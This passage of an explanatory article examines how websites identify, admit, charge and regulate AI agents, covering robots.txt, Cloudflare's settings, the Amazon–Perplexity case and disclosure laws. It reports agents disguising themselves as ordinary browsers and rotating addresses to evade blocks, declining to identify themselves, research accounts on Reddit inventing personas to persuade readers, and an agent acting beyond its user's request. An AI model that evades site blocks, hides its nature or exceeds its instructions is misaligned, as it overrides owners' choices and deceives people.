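Cloudflare replies that sites already demand logins and block shared connections, often by fingerprinting, which visitors can't see. With a credential, the browser can at least show the user what a site is requesting. Cloudflare also proposes judging any new method by whether people anywhere could still build their own device and browser and use the web with them. A site that accepted only World ID would technically pass this test, but its visitors would still have to find one company's Orb.

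Another worry is the data that issuers keep, because people can't change their irises as they would a leaked password. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues recommend that issuers store as little data as possible and submit to audits. Even a perfect issuer can't make its users fully anonymous, because sites can still track their browsers and a language model may identify them by their writing.

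Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to get one. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. Several issuers would help with both problems, and a credential that didn't depend on official papers might open some services to people who can't use them now.

Lasting bans would make moderators' mistakes more serious. AskHistorians sometimes bans real people because their answers seem AI-written. Today they can open another account, but with one credential per person they would be shut out until someone accepted their appeal. A forum that adopts such credentials therefore needs a better appeals process.

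Adler and colleagues suggest that sites keep verification optional and use it only for extra features. But they also argue that once trustworthy people verify their agents, others will grow suspicious of any agent without a credential. By the same reasoning, people who don't verify themselves would also come under suspicion.

The forum that accepts 50 posts an hour from new accounts shows how this could happen. When 1,000 bots and ten people competed for those places, each person had about a 5% chance of getting one. Suppose five of the people verify themselves and the forum publishes their posts first. They are now certain to get in, while the other five compete with the bots for the remaining 45 places and each have a chance of about 4.5%. The unverified people's chance has barely fallen, but they will still have to verify themselves if they want a good chance of being published.

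## Who decides which agents a site admits

A signature or credential can help a site recognise an agent, but someone still has to decide whether to admit it. Companies disagree about whether the site should decide when one of its own customers has sent the agent. The dispute has gone furthest in shopping. Amazon doesn't want outside assistants buying from its shop, but the AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, with an assistant that buys there.

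### The user's browser or an outside company

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the company compared its assistant in court to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. People have always chosen the software they use to view a website. Blind people use screen readers and others use ad blockers without asking each site for permission.

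The argument is also about competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. An agent that goes straight to the product skips the advertisements. If Amazon can exclude every outside agent, its customers can use only assistants that suit Amazon.

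Several organisations supported Perplexity in court. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) also carries the names of Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), the AI research group EleutherAI and two others. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of hacking law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. That position is narrower, because someone can believe that a site may block agents without believing that getting past the block should be a computer crime.

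Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps. An Amazon spokesperson said that a company that buys from other businesses for its customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon was objecting to Meta's assistant, Muse, which it says doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

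The comparison is good because the shop has to deal with the customer when an agent orders the wrong thing. Amazon follows its own principle a little loosely. According to The Information, its Buy for Me feature shows shoppers products from other retailers, who can opt out at any time. Amazon therefore doesn't ask those retailers before including them. Meta, however, refused Amazon's request to be removed from Muse.

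Sites funded by advertising have a simpler argument for refusing agents. Suppose a recipe site earns one cent each time a person views a page. If an agent reads three of its pages and gives its user a summary, the site loses up to three cents and still has to serve the pages. An ad blocker has much the same effect, but the reader still visits the site and may subscribe or leave a comment.

The comparison between an agent and a browser seems strongest when the agent does what its user could have done, at a similar pace and from the same account. It is much weaker when a company fetches pages in bulk or keeps their content.

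### robots.txt

The oldest way for a site to state its wishes is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The Dutch programmer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

In the first two lines, the site's operator asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site. In the last two, the operator asks every other crawler to avoid the search pages.

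A robots.txt file is only a request, because the server will still send disallowed pages to any visitor that asks for them. The 2022 standard states that robots.txt doesn't control access. Blocking a crawler takes a separate rule on the server that can recognise the crawler.

The standard was also written for crawlers, and companies disagree about whether it covers pages that a program fetches at a user's request. Google says its user-triggered tools generally ignore robots.txt. Amazon evidently thinks a site should be able to refuse such visits. In November 2025 it added rules against ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question (Modern Retail, 2025). OpenAI's economists had estimated that ChatGPT received about 50 million shopping questions a day. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the new rules weren't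 legally binding, so OpenAI could have ignored them.

### Cloudflare's three categories

In July 2026, Cloudflare gave its customers separate settings for three kinds of AI traffic. Site owners can block each kind everywhere, block it only on pages with advertisements, or allow it. The settings are also available on free accounts, according to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*, which also announced new defaults.

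| Category | What the bot does | Announced default for new domains from 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages to answer questions later | Allow |
| Agent | Does something for a person in real time | Block on pages with advertisements |
| Training | Collects content to train a model | Block on pages with advertisements |

Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Search agents are still admitted because they are the category most likely to send readers back to the site.

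The defaults apply to domains that join Cloudflare from that date, but another change affects existing customers. Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot collect pages for both search and training, and Cloudflare said it would start applying the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers. An owner who had blocked training, even with Cloudflare's older "Block AI bots" button, would then block Googlebot too. Owners could opt out in their security settings before 15 September.

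The change pressures Google to use separate crawlers, but until it does, site owners bear the risk. A small site that blocks Googlebot may lose the search traffic it depends on, and an owner who pressed a button marked "AI bots" a year earlier might not expect this loss.

Cloudflare is also testing an addition to robots.txt that lets site owners state how a bot may use a page. With "use=immediate" the bot may not store anything, with "use=reference" it may index and quote the page with a link, and with "use=full" it may reproduce the page. Like the rest of the file, the setting only expresses a preference, but a bot that Cloudflare catches ignoring it will lose its Verified status.

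These defaults protect advertising revenue more than they prevent spam. If a forum shows advertisements on its discussion pages but not on its registration page, the defaults would stop an agent from reading the discussions but still let it reach the registration form. Cloudflare's longer list of bot behaviours has an entry for checkouts but none for posting comments or registering.

### Charging crawlers

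An owner can also ask for money. Cloudflare introduced a system called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025, which works roughly like this:

1. The owner sets a price per request and decides which crawlers to charge, admit free or block.
2. A crawler that has registered for payment signs its request, so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill.
3. Cloudflare replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
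4. The crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price. It can save a step by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
5. Cloudflare sends the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the owner.

Kernel.org once counted 40,000 requests a minute. At that rate, charging a tenth of a cent per request would come to $57,600 a day. No crawler's operator would pay that for pages of old code changes, so the charge would more likely reduce the number of requests, which would be just as good for kernel.org.

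A site can't charge crawlers much more than it would cost them to avoid paying. Suppose a crawler can secretly fetch a page through a residential proxy for 0.05 cents. If the site charges 0.03 cents, paying is cheaper, but at 1 cent an operator who doesn't fear a lawsuit or a bad reputation will use the proxy. Paid crawling therefore depends on detecting crawlers that evade payment, and will probably work best with large companies that have both money and reputations to protect.

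### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading sites' rules. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had forbidden it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and forbade all bots in their robots.txt files. It then asked Perplexity's search service about the domains and received detailed answers.

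According to Cloudflare, Perplexity first tried its declared bots and, when a site blocked them, used a hidden crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and switched between IP addresses and networks. Cloudflare estimated that the hidden crawler made three to six million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the hidden crawler.

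Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare described. Perplexity also rejected the word "crawler", saying it fetched these pages only when a user's question needed them, and didn't store them or train on them. On this view, its assistant was acting like a person who opens a page to look something up.

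Cloudflare may have miscounted Perplexity's requests, since many companies rent the same browsers. That wouldn't explain why something fetched pages on Cloudflare's test domains that robots.txt had closed to every bot. Perplexity's better defence is that robots.txt shouldn't apply to pages fetched at a user's request. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify posing as Chrome after a site has blocked the declared bot, because the disguise overrides the owner's decision. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it gained from the publicity, but anyone could have repeated its test.

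### Amazon's lawsuit

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity in about late 2024 to stop using shopping agents, and Perplexity agreed but started again with its Comet browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to label requests from Comet's assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal letter, then sued in November 2025.

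It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company that sues under it must show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. On this reasoning, a customer can't authorize an agent to enter their account if the shop objects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity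 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the judges understood the technology:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
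3. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click.
4. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's.

The judges concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity or its assistant, had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA covers access by a person, and the assistant is a tool. Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, courts interpret its ambiguities in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for using an agent.

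An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, had gone the other way. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. Power Ventures had connected to Facebook from its own computers.

An agent's legal position therefore depends heavily on where it runs. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot, so a court might well find that Meta, rather than the user, is visiting Amazon. Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their tools use. This is awkward for sites, because an agent on its user's own computer now has the stronger legal position and is also the hardest kind to tell from the user.

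The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left other legal claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint with the district court. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun to block Muse. Muse's users saw a message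 saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to as customers.

Contract law moves the risk to the customer. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that people could face legal trouble if they don't check whether each site they visit allows their software. He accepts that sites need some power to refuse visitors so they can stop hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more of it than they need.

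### Laws on disclosure

None of this litigation requires an agent to tell other people that it is a machine. Laws against spam and deception come closer to requiring this, but most only partly cover comment spam.

The US CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, lets companies send advertising by email without asking first. They must use honest sender details and subject lines, give a postal address, and stop within ten business days if the recipient objects. The Act gave prosecutors and internet providers a way to pursue spammers, and respectable companies added unsubscribe links, but spammers who hid their identity had little reason to obey it. It also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent, and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

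Congress wrote the CAN-SPAM Act for email, so it doesn't obviously cover a comment on a blog. Courts have applied it to messages within social networks. In 2008 Facebook won an $873 million judgment against a Canadian who had sent its members more than four million spam messages, though it said it didn't expect to collect the money.

Since July 2019, California's bot-disclosure law has forbidden using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Bot operators can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot. As passed, the law covers only accounts that are almost entirely automated, on sites with at least ten million US visitors a month.

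An agent that poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit would probably break this law. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview invented a rape victim but probably wouldn't have broken it, because they sold nothing and sought no votes in an election. The law also doesn't cover the small forums and blogs where much comment spam appears.

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That seems to cover an agent that replies to strangers on a forum. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

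The Act's separate duty to label published AI text is narrower. It covers text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. It probably wouldn't cover a planted recommendation for a kettle. A spammer with an open-weight model also won't add a mark that helps filters find the spam.

### Who answers for an agent's abuse

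The person who wrote an older bot usually also ran it and profited from it. With an AI assistant, a user gives the order, a company runs the agent, and another company may supply the model.

An AI agent can't be held legally responsible for its actions. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

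Users should answer for what they ask an agent to do. Someone who tells an assistant to advertise a casino in forty discussions is responsible for those posts, however polite the assistant is. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent does something the user never requested, which the operator of the matplotlib agent said had happened. He could at least have supervised it, whereas a customer who asks a commercial assistant to find a plumber has far less control over how it does so.

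In such cases the company that runs the assistant is better placed to prevent harm, because it chooses what the agent may do without asking and can stop it everywhere at once. American courts have sometimes held companies responsible for what customers did with their tools. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and passed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. He expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker helps its users, but it is not yet clear how much help would make the maker liable.

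A model provider is usually further from the harm. It seems fair to blame a provider that ignores credible reports of a customer's abuse, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the developer of an open-weight model, which has no customer to cut off.

Even clear legal rules would seldom help a forum. At the 12.5 cents of moderator time per comment assumed earlier, reviewing a thousand spam comments costs $125, far less than hiring a lawyer, and the spammer may be anonymous and abroad. The law is therefore much more useful against Meta or Perplexity than against the people who send most comment spam.

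### Rules for each kind of action

A site has to rely mostly on its own rules to decide which agents to admit. A blanket rule allowing or banning agents is too crude for a site where visitors do several things, because the harm an agent can do depends on the action. Someone can delete a bad post in seconds, but a wrong order costs money to return, and a thousand new accounts can rig votes for months.

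| Action | A possible rule for agents | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Admit them up to a request limit | Heavy users have to wait |
| Posting | Allow it from the user's own account, with a label and within that user's limit | Some readers will skip labelled posts |
| Voting | People only | One click per vote |
| Buying | The agent fills the basket and the user confirms the order | A few seconds per order |
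| Opening an account | The agent fills in the form and the user completes the last step | Some people will need help with that step |

Asking a customer to confirm an agent's action is worthwhile when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the customer's time. At $15 an hour, ten seconds of that time is worth about four cents. If an agent chooses the wrong product in 2% of orders and a return costs $5, mistakes cost ten cents per order on average, so asking makes sense as long as the customer would notice most of them. Asking before every page view would also cost four cents each time but would prevent almost no mistakes.

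The site also needs to know that a person, rather than the agent, confirmed. An agent with access to its user's mailbox can click an emailed link, so a fingerprint or PIN on the user's phone is a better check. It still won't stop a spammer willing to unlock the phone for each new account, but it makes opening a thousand accounts tedious.

A member and their agent should share one posting limit. If the limit is 29 posts a day and the agent has made 20, the member has nine left. A forum that still receives too many posts could require approval for each task an agent performs, as Wikipedia does for bots, though only a site with plenty of volunteers can judge the requests.

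Rules like these fail if declared agents are worse off than hidden ones. Suppose a forum allows declared agents five posts a day but lets ordinary accounts make 29. An operator who hides the agent gets nearly six times as many posts, and the forum can no longer tell who is following its rules. The forum would do better to give both the same limit and respond differently when something goes wrong. If a declared agent posts something bad, the moderators can delete the post and contact the operator. If they find an undeclared agent, they can close its account.
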